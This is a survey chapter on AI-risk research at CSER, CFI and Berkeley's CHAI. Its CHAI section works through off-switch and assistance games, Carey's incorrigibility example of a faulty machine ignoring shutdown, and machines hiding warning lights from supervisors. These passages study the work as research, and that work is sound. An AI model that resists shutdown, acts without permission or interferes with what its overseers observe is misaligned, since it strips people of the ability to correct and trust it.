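CSER's best-known publication on AI, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), examined how criminals, terrorists and governments could deliberately use the technology to do harm. Miles Brundage worked at FHI and Shahar Avin at CSER. Their 24 co-authors included staff of OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (which campaigns for civil liberties online) and the Center for a New American Security (a think tank in Washington). Two of these co-authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found the AI company Anthropic.

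The work grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The group considered only techniques that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or seemed plausible within about five years. They set aside unintended harms, such as mass unemployment or a race between developers who neglect safety. The work hardly discusses machines with goals of their own, which are central to Bostrom's writing.

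According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, AI would change threats in several ways. It would make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. It would make new attacks possible, including attacks on the AI systems that other people rely on. Attacks would also become more precise and harder to trace. An email fraudster, for example, can send one crude message to a million people, or study a single victim and write something that person is likely to believe. The tailored message works better but takes hours of skilled labour. If software can do the research and the writing, the fraudster can send convincing, tailored messages to many people.

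Short fictional scenarios illustrate threats to digital, physical and political security. In one, the administrator of a building's robots sees an online advertisement for a model train set, targeted to her interests, and infects her computer by opening the brochure. In another, an assassin hides a bomb in an ordinary cleaning robot, which joins the other robots at a finance ministry, cleans alongside them, and explodes when it recognises the minister's face. In the third, the malicious user is the state. A man who is angry about corruption complains online and orders materials for a protest, and the police come for him because a computer has predicted that he will cause trouble.

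Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. Policy-makers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that others can misuse their work, and should warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practice from disciplines with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion. The group also asked whether researchers should always publish everything immediately, a sensitive question among researchers who prided themselves on openness.

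None of the three scenarios comes close to causing human extinction. The report belongs in the work of an existential risk centre only if smaller harms can combine with other dangers or weaken a society's ability to deal with them, which is CSER's general argument. Officials and security specialists could discuss the report without first accepting any claims about superintelligence, which was a practical advantage.

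CSER published another report on misuse in June 2026. According to Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, the Cambridge researchers think cybercrime may be the most immediate danger from advanced AI. They say that AI can now find weaknesses in software, write convincing fraudulent emails in several languages and help to coordinate complicated attacks. In 2018, email fraud using AI was still a forecast. The researchers also discuss two dangers that owe more to recent progress: AI agents that carry out long series of actions with little supervision, and future models that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons.

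According to Anadolu, the researchers want rigorous testing before release, more openness from developers about their most advanced systems, and closer cooperation between governments, companies and security experts. Unlike MIRI, they don't ask for a halt to AI development. This fits the report's focus on misuse, since better safeguards can reduce the harm people do with AI they can control. MIRI wants a halt because it fears that nobody will be able to control AI.

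CSER researchers also look for points where governments could intervene. A report that the University of Cambridge described in *Aim policies at 'hardware' to ensure AI safety, say experts* argued that chips and data centres may be the most effective targets for policies to reduce risk. Software can be copied in seconds, but a large data centre is hard to hide and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Governments similarly control uranium because it is easier to track than the knowledge of how to make a bomb. This similarity gives some support to CSER's belief that people who study one danger can learn from another. Cambridge researchers have also proposed a worldwide "red team" of hackers to test AI systems by attacking them, and rewards for people who discover biases in algorithms.

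These projects concern both present and future systems, so they overlap with CFI's work. Ó hÉigeartaigh leads the two centres' joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. Its researchers study which AI developments could have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, recommend ways to influence those effects, and work with governments and companies to carry out the recommendations. The University of Cambridge cites the search for overlooked risk scenarios, including malicious uses, as an example of this work.

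### How the Leverhulme Centre grew out of CSER

In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, announced a new centre to study the long-term opportunities and challenges of AI. He had developed the proposal at CSER in response to a call for bold and disruptive ideas from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. CSER was still hiring its own staff at the time, and planned to recruit a postdoctoral researcher on AI policy the following spring.

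The new centre was independent of CSER and had a wider brief. Safe and beneficial AI would be at its core, but Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to put CSER's concern with catastrophe and superintelligence "in a broader context". He mentioned autonomous weapons, the responsible development of technology and the different kinds of intelligence that might exist. The last of these matters because a machine may be much better than a person at some tasks and much worse at others, although people often imagine AI as further along the same scale as themselves.

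Price directed the centre, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge machine learning specialist, as his deputy. Three other universities joined as "spokes", led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, who opened CHAI the next year. Together they expected to create about ten postdoctoral posts in various disciplines. The grant was for ten years, which Ó hÉigeartaigh considered one of its most important features because talented people could now expect lasting careers in the field.

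The partnership has since changed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* lists spokes at Imperial and Berkeley but none at Oxford. It also lists an unusual range of disciplines, from machine learning and engineering to literary studies, media studies and design.

CFI's public work tends to focus on AI's present effects. In 2020 Cambridge researchers argued that pictures and stories about AI show it overwhelmingly as white, and so leave people of colour out of the imagined future. In 2021 they warned that AI systems introduced hurriedly during the Covid-19 pandemic could harm disadvantaged groups. In 2022 the University of Cambridge announced a project at CFI to prevent new technology from embedding existing inequalities of gender and class. *Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures*, by the Universities of Cambridge and Bonn, describes a programme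 in which researchers at CFI and Bonn study how to design AI with social justice and the environment in mind.

Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI and a designer by background, tries to turn such research into advice that companies can use. She works with engineers at Imperial two days a week. She recommends, for example, that a system asking for personal information give a good reason, so that users decide for themselves and don't feel tricked. Though far removed from superintelligence, this advice concerns manipulation, which would also matter if the system were far more persuasive than any person.

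### Are present harms and future dangers one subject?

CFI's wide brief covers both sides of a division that had become common among people who study AI. Some researchers worked on problems already visible, such as threats to privacy, biased algorithms, accidents with self-driving cars and the ethics of autonomous weapons. Others worked on what might happen if machines came to exceed human abilities in general. The two groups often had different training, published in different places and suspected each other of wasting time.

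Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016), who quoted her in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found that many people working in AI had little patience with the subject because existing systems were nowhere near superintelligent.

Stephen Cave, a philosopher who headed CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who headed CSER, replied in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a short article in a scientific journal. They accept that the two sets of issues differ and that the long-term ones are less certain. But they argue that the two have many links, so researchers who concentrate on one set have good reasons to take work on the other seriously.

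Such links are easy to find, and some are technical. A bank that cannot tell why its software refuses a loan has a small version of the problem that operators of a much more powerful system would face, and a method for inspecting the software's reasoning might help both. Other links are political. The first AI laws create regulators, definitions and habits that will remain after the technology changes, so a badly designed agency could hamper efforts to control later systems. Present harms can also reduce a society's ability to cope with future ones. If AI-made forgeries leave people unable to agree on what is happening, they will find it harder to agree on how to respond to a dangerous AI system.

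These examples show that the two kinds of work can help each other, but not how often they do. Much research on bias concerns the history of particular groups and the law of particular countries, and may have little bearing on alignment. Some of the theory of superintelligent agents does not apply to a loan system. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh need to show only that each side should know what the other is doing, and the examples are enough to support that.

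Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of CFI went further in "Beyond Near- and Long-Term" (2020). They argued that the two labels are themselves confused because they run several questions together. A researcher might be called "long-term" for any of the following reasons:

- Capabilities: the research concerns much more advanced systems than those that exist.
- Impacts: it concerns effects that lie far in the future.
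- Certainty: it concerns effects that are speculative and poorly understood.
- Extremity: it concerns only effects on a very large scale.

These often go together, but they don't have to. A government might use existing face recognition to make itself almost impossible to overthrow, and the consequences could be extreme and last for generations. This topic doesn't fit clearly into either near-term or long-term research, so researchers in each group may leave it to the other. The table applies the four questions to this case and two more familiar ones.

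| Topic | Capabilities needed | When the effects are felt | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased software for deciding on loans | Present | Now | Fairly high | Moderate for society, serious for those refused |
| A lasting dictatorship supported by surveillance | Mostly present | Now and for generations | Uncertain | Extreme |
| Loss of control over superintelligent AI | Far beyond the present in 2020 | Unknown | Very uncertain | Extreme |

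Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to say which of these questions separates them from their colleagues. They hoped clearer language would help the two groups collaborate and notice neglected topics. Their case has become stronger since 2020, because a label based on time goes out of date when the technology moves quickly. AI agents that act for long periods with little supervision would once have been a topic for people interested in the distant future, but in CSER's June 2026 report they appear next to fraud and false news.

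The labels do reflect some real disagreements, though. In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions differences over timescale and capabilities, and deeper ones over values and facts. People who think extinction is reasonably likely and incomparably worse than any injustice will want most of the money and talent to go to preventing it, while those who find the scenario far-fetched will see each post devoted to it as taken from people who are suffering now. The two groups may understand each other perfectly and still compete for the same grants. Better terminology will not remove Crawford's objection, which is about how to share limited attention.

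The two sides may also want opposite policies. If a company publishes the full workings of a powerful model, outside researchers can examine it for bias and smaller firms can use it without depending on a few large companies, but criminals can also remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. People most worried about concentrated power and those most worried about catastrophic misuse could disagree about whether to publish, even if both are thinking about the long term.

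In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) proposed a different division, between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Those who worry about present harms and those who worry about superintelligence are then on the same side, and both gain when more AI researchers accept responsibility for the effects of their work. This may be a good tactic, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget between the two groups.

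*Bridging the gap* takes another proposal from law. Judges with different theories of justice can often agree on how to decide a particular case, which legal scholars call an "incompletely theorized agreement". People concerned with AI could likewise support the same measure for different reasons. A requirement to test systems before release, for example, appeals both to someone worried about discrimination and to someone worried about loss of control. This answers part of Crawford's objection, because a single law can serve both purposes without doubling the effort. The approach works only while the two groups want the same measure, and it would not settle the argument over publishing models.

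### The institute that houses both centres

Cave became director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity when it took in both centres in 2023. Its third member, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, differs from the other two because its researchers build AI systems. One of its doctoral students, Aleesha Hamid, has been improving software that lets people with severe disabilities type by moving their eyes. Anna Korhonen, who directs the centre, wanted to bring together people who develop AI and people who study its consequences.

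The institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities. At its launch it planned work on the lessons of Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI and the development of AI that responds to emotion. Cave gave a practical reason for studying present and future systems in one place. Governments take years to write and apply a law, so they need some idea of what AI will be able to do in five or ten years. Without it, he said, "we risk regulating redundant technology". This is perhaps the most persuasive form of the argument he made with Ó hÉigeartaigh, because even officials with no interest in superintelligence have to make forecasts.

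The arrangement makes it easy for a researcher worried about loss of control to find a philosopher, a historian or an engineer to talk to, but it has the disadvantage of making AI risk one interest among many. In the summer of 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced projects including an observatory for digital wellbeing and a programme called AI for Social Good. In July it also reported on CFI members' involvement in an EU scientific panel.

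CFI has put much of its effort into teaching. Cambridge announced CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society in 2020, describing it as the first of its kind in Britain. A second degree, on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, followed in 2023. The first course has attracted employees of large technology companies, lawyers, artists, journalists and people from city councils and the health service. These students can already influence how organisations buy and use AI, although the course has to divide its time between extreme risks and other subjects.

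CSER did the same more recently, opening a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, medicine and politics. They graduated in July 2026, and Feder reports that they are going into finance, the civil service and think tanks. The centre plans to admit its first doctoral students in autumn 2027.

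CSER's research in 2026 ranges widely. Amadae, who came from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, studies nuclear war, collective action on climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. In May 2026 the university announced that it was helping to launch an open course on nuclear weapons. One CSER researcher has developed a bond index that would let large investors see where their money goes and avoid companies in fossil fuels or AI. Others have worked inside government departments, advising civil servants on arms control and internet regulation. CSER staff have also run role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily they can make decisions that bring a war closer. Amadae told Feder it was "eye-opening" how readily participants agreed to buy more kinds of weapons.

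## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI: changing how AI systems are designed

FHI's researchers mostly looked for ways to contain or correct a machine with a goal of its own. Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, thinks engineers make the mistake earlier, when they give the machine a fixed goal. He wants computer scientists to instead build machines that start out unsure what people want and have to find out.

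### The case against fixed objectives

In the usual approach to AI, an engineer writes down an objective and the machine looks for the behaviour that best achieves it. This works well if the objective is right, but it can easily be wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, over and over.

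A mistake in a weak machine's objective is a nuisance, because somebody notices and turns the machine off. A more capable machine can find more unexpected ways to satisfy a badly written objective, and Bostrom argues that self-preservation gives it a reason to stop people from turning it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's summary of the problem, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

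Russell argues that if people can rarely write down everything they care about, checking objectives more carefully will not remove the danger. A paper he co-wrote on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning ends by recommending "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all". The machine should instead serve people's real preferences, which its designers do not specify in advance and which it has to learn from what people do. Russell keeps the agent, which Drexler would replace with services, but changes its objective.

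This diagnosis makes safety a problem for computer science itself. If the field's standard picture of an intelligent machine is wrong, the professors who teach it are best placed to correct it. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the centre's annual workshop, first held in May 2017, aimed to "reorient the field of artificial intelligence" towards systems provably beneficial to humans.

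### The founders and their research topics

Seven professors joined Russell at the launch, according to Open Philanthropy, whose grant of about $5.6 million covered most of the cost. Three were his colleagues at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel, who teaches robots by demonstration; Anca Dragan, who studies how robots and people work together; and the psychologist Tom Griffiths, who builds mathematical models of human thinking. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were computer scientists at Cornell. The other two were at Michigan: Michael Wellman, who works on game theory and markets, and Satinder Singh Baveja, who specializes in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

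The launch announcement named four topics that the centre might study:

- Value alignment, for example by working out people's goals from several sources, such as text and video.
- Objectives that contain terms a machine can only partly observe or define, such as "health" or "death".
- The structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited powers of calculation.
- Conceptual questions, such as what an ideal system of values would be like, how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over time.

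The third topic explains why a computer science centre wanted a psychologist. A chess player who loses has made bad moves, but a machine that assumed every move was deliberate would infer that the player wanted to lose. To infer what people want from their behaviour, the machine needs a realistic account of how they make mistakes.

Russell told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that the work was "obviously in the very early stages", but it had already produced the formal model behind much of the centre's reputation.

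### How an assistance game works

An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine helps a person whose goals it does not know and must learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Plain inverse reinforcement learning means watching someone's behaviour and working backwards to the goal that would explain it. The 2016 model turns this into a game for two players, the person and the machine, with these parts:

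- a set of states *s* that the world can be in
- a set of actions *h* for the person and another set of actions *m* for the machine
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, once the present state and both actions are known
- a parameter *θ*, which describes what the person wants and which only the person knows
- a reward *R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; *θ*), which is the same for both players
- starting probabilities for the state and for *θ*, which both players know
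- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At each step both players see the state and choose actions, and the world moves to a new state. The goal of both is to maximise the expected sum of all rewards, each multiplied by *γ* once for every step of delay. The machine is not given *θ*, so it can only estimate how much reward an action will bring.

The machine learns what the person wants without adopting those desires as its own. A robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the owner, not to seek coffee for itself. Its objective stays the same while its estimate of what will serve the person improves.

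Because the reward is shared, the machine has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach, though neither behaviour is programmed in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

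If the machine has learned nothing, its best choice is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever *θ* is. Making 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. If the machine has first watched the person make two staples, and she makes what she likes best, it can infer that *θ* is below one half. Its average estimate of *θ* then falls to one quarter, and making 90 staples is worth an expected 90 × ¾ = 67.5. By symmetry, the gain is the same if she makes two paperclips, so watching her raises the expected value of the machine's work from 50 to 67.5.

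The person can do better by considering how the machine will respond to her choice. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the machine will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the machine's. Over both turns, making only staples is worth 92(1 − *θ*) to her, making only paperclips is worth 92*θ*, and making one of each is worth 51. She should therefore make one of each when *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

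For the same reason, asking a question is worth the little time it takes if some possible answer would change what the machine does next. A robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under supervision even if the first results are undrinkable. A machine with a fixed objective may also ask for facts, but it has no reason to ask whether its objective is the right one.

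Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid on which some places were worth more than others, and the robot then had to navigate alone from a random starting point. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstration designed to teach visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the teaching demonstrations led to better results on all three measures. Robots learned best when they expected the person to be fairly competent but not perfect.

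*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a machine can learn about a person's goal if it assumes that she acts only to complete the task. Suppose the kitchen is the best place to go for coffee, while the kitchen and the café next door are equally good for tea. If a machine that initially considers the two goals equally likely sees the person enter the kitchen, its confidence that she wants coffee can rise only to two thirds, however reliably she acts. If the kitchen were the single best place for both, the machine would learn nothing. The person can overcome this limit by choosing actions that distinguish her goal from others, provided the machine interprets them with this in mind.

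Finding the best strategies for both players is computationally hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by showing that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about *θ*. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) then reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could now solve, the simulated person still acted to teach the robot, and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

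Each of these games involves only one person. They are not enough to handle the "tradeoffs among humans" on CHAI's original list, because a machine that serves several people must decide how much weight to give each person's preferences, and it cannot learn that by observing any one of them.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game applies the same idea to Russell's coffee robot. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human control; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

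Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the machine defers to someone who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore best achieves its objective by leaving its off switch alone.

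Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action turning out well and some to it turning out badly. The reasoning resembles the standard result that free, accurate information cannot make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

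The result holds only if the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If a faulty fuse switched the machine off half the time at random, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. The machine must also be unsure of the action's value, because a machine whose fixed objective scores the action at +10 can only lose by letting someone stop it.

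### When the person makes mistakes

Real people do not always judge correctly. Let the person make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

The expected payoff from deferring to the supervisor is 4.6 when the supervisor's error rate, *e*, is 10 per cent, 2.5 when it is 25 per cent, and zero when it is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Above that rate the machine does better to switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. An incompetent supervisor is a more serious problem when the machine is optimistic about its plan, because the machine's best alternative to deferring is then to go ahead without permission. The table uses the same two payoffs, +10 and −20, and varies only the machine's confidence.

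| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being best | What the machine does beyond that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without permission |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all | Acts without permission |

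A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when little is at stake. In their formula, the person allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 10, she allows the good action 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent. Deferring is then worth about 3.4 in the first example.

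When the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = *σ*² × *k* − |*μ*| × *C*.

Here *k* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its real value, and *C* is the probability that she will overrule the machine's best guess. Deferring makes sense for a machine that is very uncertain and has a supervisor whose choices follow her interests, but not for one that is confident in its guess and likely to be overruled.

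### Does a machine that has learned enough stop deferring?

The table points to a problem with relying on uncertainty to make a machine defer. The machine in an assistance game is supposed to learn the person's preferences, and as it becomes more confident about them, it defers less. At 60 per cent confidence it defers even to a very unreliable supervisor, but at 99 per cent it ignores anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a machine that is certain of the person's preferences has no reason to defer unless she is perfectly rational.

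One reply is that a machine sometimes ought to behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's purpose is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Likewise, in the table's example, if the 99 per cent estimate is accurate and the supervisor errs 5 per cent of the time, the person is better off, on average, with a machine that goes ahead.

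Another reply is that the two players may know different facts. A machine could understand someone's preferences perfectly and still not know that the bridge ahead has collapsed. It would then have good reason to obey a person who tells it to stop.

Both replies are sound as long as the machine's confidence is accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If designers try to be safe by keeping it much less sure than the evidence warrants, it will often fail to recognise which actions are worth proposing. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine has to choose from, so it is greatest in the complicated systems that people may most want to keep unsure.

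The game also leaves out much that would matter in practice. It consists of one decision, and the machine's only evidence is whether the person uses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide whether to act.

### Carey's objection: a machine that is uncertain about the wrong thing

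People usually want an emergency switch in case the designers have made a mistake. Carey (2017) examines that case in the MIRI-supported paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* and finds that uncertainty may give no protection.

In Carey's simplest game, the machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52*θ*. The parameter *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus sign, and the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52*θ*. The result is either 2 or 54, and both are higher than the safe action's value of 1.

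The faulty machine is still uncertain about *θ*, but no answer would change its choice, so it has nothing to gain by listening. If the person tells it to shut down, it carries on. She loses 50 whenever the fault and the bad value of *θ* coincide, which happens in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2 from the game, she loses on average whatever she does.

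Carey considers several fixes. If the programmers make the machine obey every shutdown command automatically, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. This fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly. Armstrong proposed making a machine indifferent to being switched off by giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing. Under a simple version of this scheme, the machine avoids the switch for the slightest advantage, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

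CHAI researchers suggested in 2017 that a machine should obey every order for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it should keep obeying permanently. Carey's counterexample is a machine that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action forever.

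Carey's argument also applies to subtler mistakes than a wrong plus sign, such as wrong starting probabilities or a wrong discount factor. To be safe, the machine would have to be unsure about everything that might matter, but nobody can carry out the calculations for all possible worlds and all possible values. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify and which overrides the rest of the system even when the rest is full of errors. The machine must have no incentive to remove this module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it.

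*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents corrigibility as a research direction, citing Carey's result. It compares an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities and manipulation to avoid being fired.

Carey disagrees with CHAI less than it may seem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named faulty models as a subject for later work and warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a system with a verified module as an assistance game. But he does show that uncertainty alone is not enough to make a machine accept correction, which was the more ambitious hope. Designers also have to make the machine uncertain about the right things, and they need an off switch that still works if they fail.

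### When the person sees only part of the situation

The original off-switch game assumes that the person can judge whether an action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes this assumption and gives each player only some of the evidence about the state of the world.

Suppose a machine could run a program that is worth +10 if it works. Half the time, the machine can detect that the program is certain to work. The other half of the time it cannot, and the program will do damage worth −20 if a warning light is on. Only the person can see the light, which is on 40 per cent of the time in both cases.

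If the machine always defers, the person allows the program when the light is off. When the light is on, she does not know whether the warning is genuine. Allowing the program would then be worth half of 10 minus half of 20, or −5, so she rightly stops it. Always deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the machine instead runs the program without asking whenever it knows the program is safe, and defers otherwise, the safe half of the cases contributes 5 and the other half contributes 3, for a total of 8. Although both players want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes, the best arrangement has the machine bypass her half the time.

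The machine could also reach 8 by always asking for permission but turning off the warning light whenever it detected that the warning was false. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies such behaviour and defines interference as an action that leaves the person's view of the world less informative than some other available action would.

The interference in this example is hard to deal with because it helps the person. A supervisor who caught a machine hiding warnings could not tell from that alone whether it was helping or deceiving her. If the machine could explain that a warning was false, it could defer without any loss, which is one reason the subject of both papers leads to questions about communication. But an explanation is useful only if the person has grounds to believe it, and a machine with a faulty objective could give the same explanation.

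### A larger test in Minecraft

Until recently most assistance games were tiny, with perhaps ten possible goals and tasks such as collecting lemons on a grid, so critics could reasonably doubt that the idea would ever apply to a realistic problem. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, built a much larger game in *AssistanceZero* (2025). In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house out of blocks while an assistant that hasn't seen the plan tries to help. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point each time either one places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point each time either one does so incorrectly.

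Under a standard training method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could build instead.

Their method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by looking ahead through possible moves. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses those estimates to plan its actions.

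Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Simulated builders that maximised their reward worked faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Builders that copied the recordings predicted well but worked too slowly. A builder that combined copying with planning was the closest to real people overall, and the researchers used it to compare their assistant with two others. One predicted what the person would do next and did it when its confidence was high, much as code-completion programs do. The other was trained further to imitate an expert human helper.

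| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in an assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from correction. After someone broke one or two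 misplaced blocks, it would remove others with the same fault.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the plan of a house is exact and fixed, while most human aims are vague and change. Also, nobody in the study needed to switch off an assistant that had misunderstood what people value.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to apply the method to language models. Developers now train most AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. This rewards an answer that fools the rater as much as a good one, and because people usually rate one reply at a time, it gives the model little incentive to ask what the user meant. In the proposed alternative, one language model would play a user with a hidden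 task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the task had been done. The assistant would not be rewarded for fooling the user, but it could still be rewarded for fooling the judge. The method therefore needs a judge that is hard to deceive, or a check that does not depend on judgement, such as running hidden tests on a computer program.

### The centre in 2025 and 2026

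Russell remains the centre's public face. *stuart russell*, a profile by the American AI policy group ARI, lists him as the centre's director, and he also directs Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Mark Nitzberg, a computer scientist who has founded and run several technology companies, is executive director. *Mark Nitzberg*, a profile on the website of the research organisation FAR AI, also lists him as interim head of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI.

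CHAI's *Our People* lists researchers whose interests now go well beyond assistance games. Ben Plaut studies how AI models handle unfamiliar inputs, because he thinks many safety failures happen when a model applies what it has learned where it no longer holds. Michael Cohen has identified conditions under which an advanced machine that plans far ahead would probably escape human control, and has worked on designs that avoid those conditions, including one that makes the machine pessimistic. He has also worked on regulation to prevent extinction, whereas CHAI's founding idea was to change the machine itself. Jonathan Stray designs recommender systems for news, and Brian Judge studies the politics and economics of AI.

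Some entries on the list are years out of date, so it is a better record of who has worked at the centre than of who works there now. In 2016 Russell hoped to train the researchers who would continue the work, and many of his former students and colleagues have since moved to influential posts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who worked on assistance games with more realistic models of people, became a professor at Princeton. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave founded FAR AI. Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis went to Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins went to OpenAI.

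## Institutes outside the universities: MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and LawZero

Several of CHAI's former researchers now run non-profits, and four of the institutes founded to study existential risk from AI also work outside universities. One advantage of independence is that an institute can hire anyone who seems able to do the work. Yudkowsky, who never went to university, could hardly have led a research programme in a computer science department.

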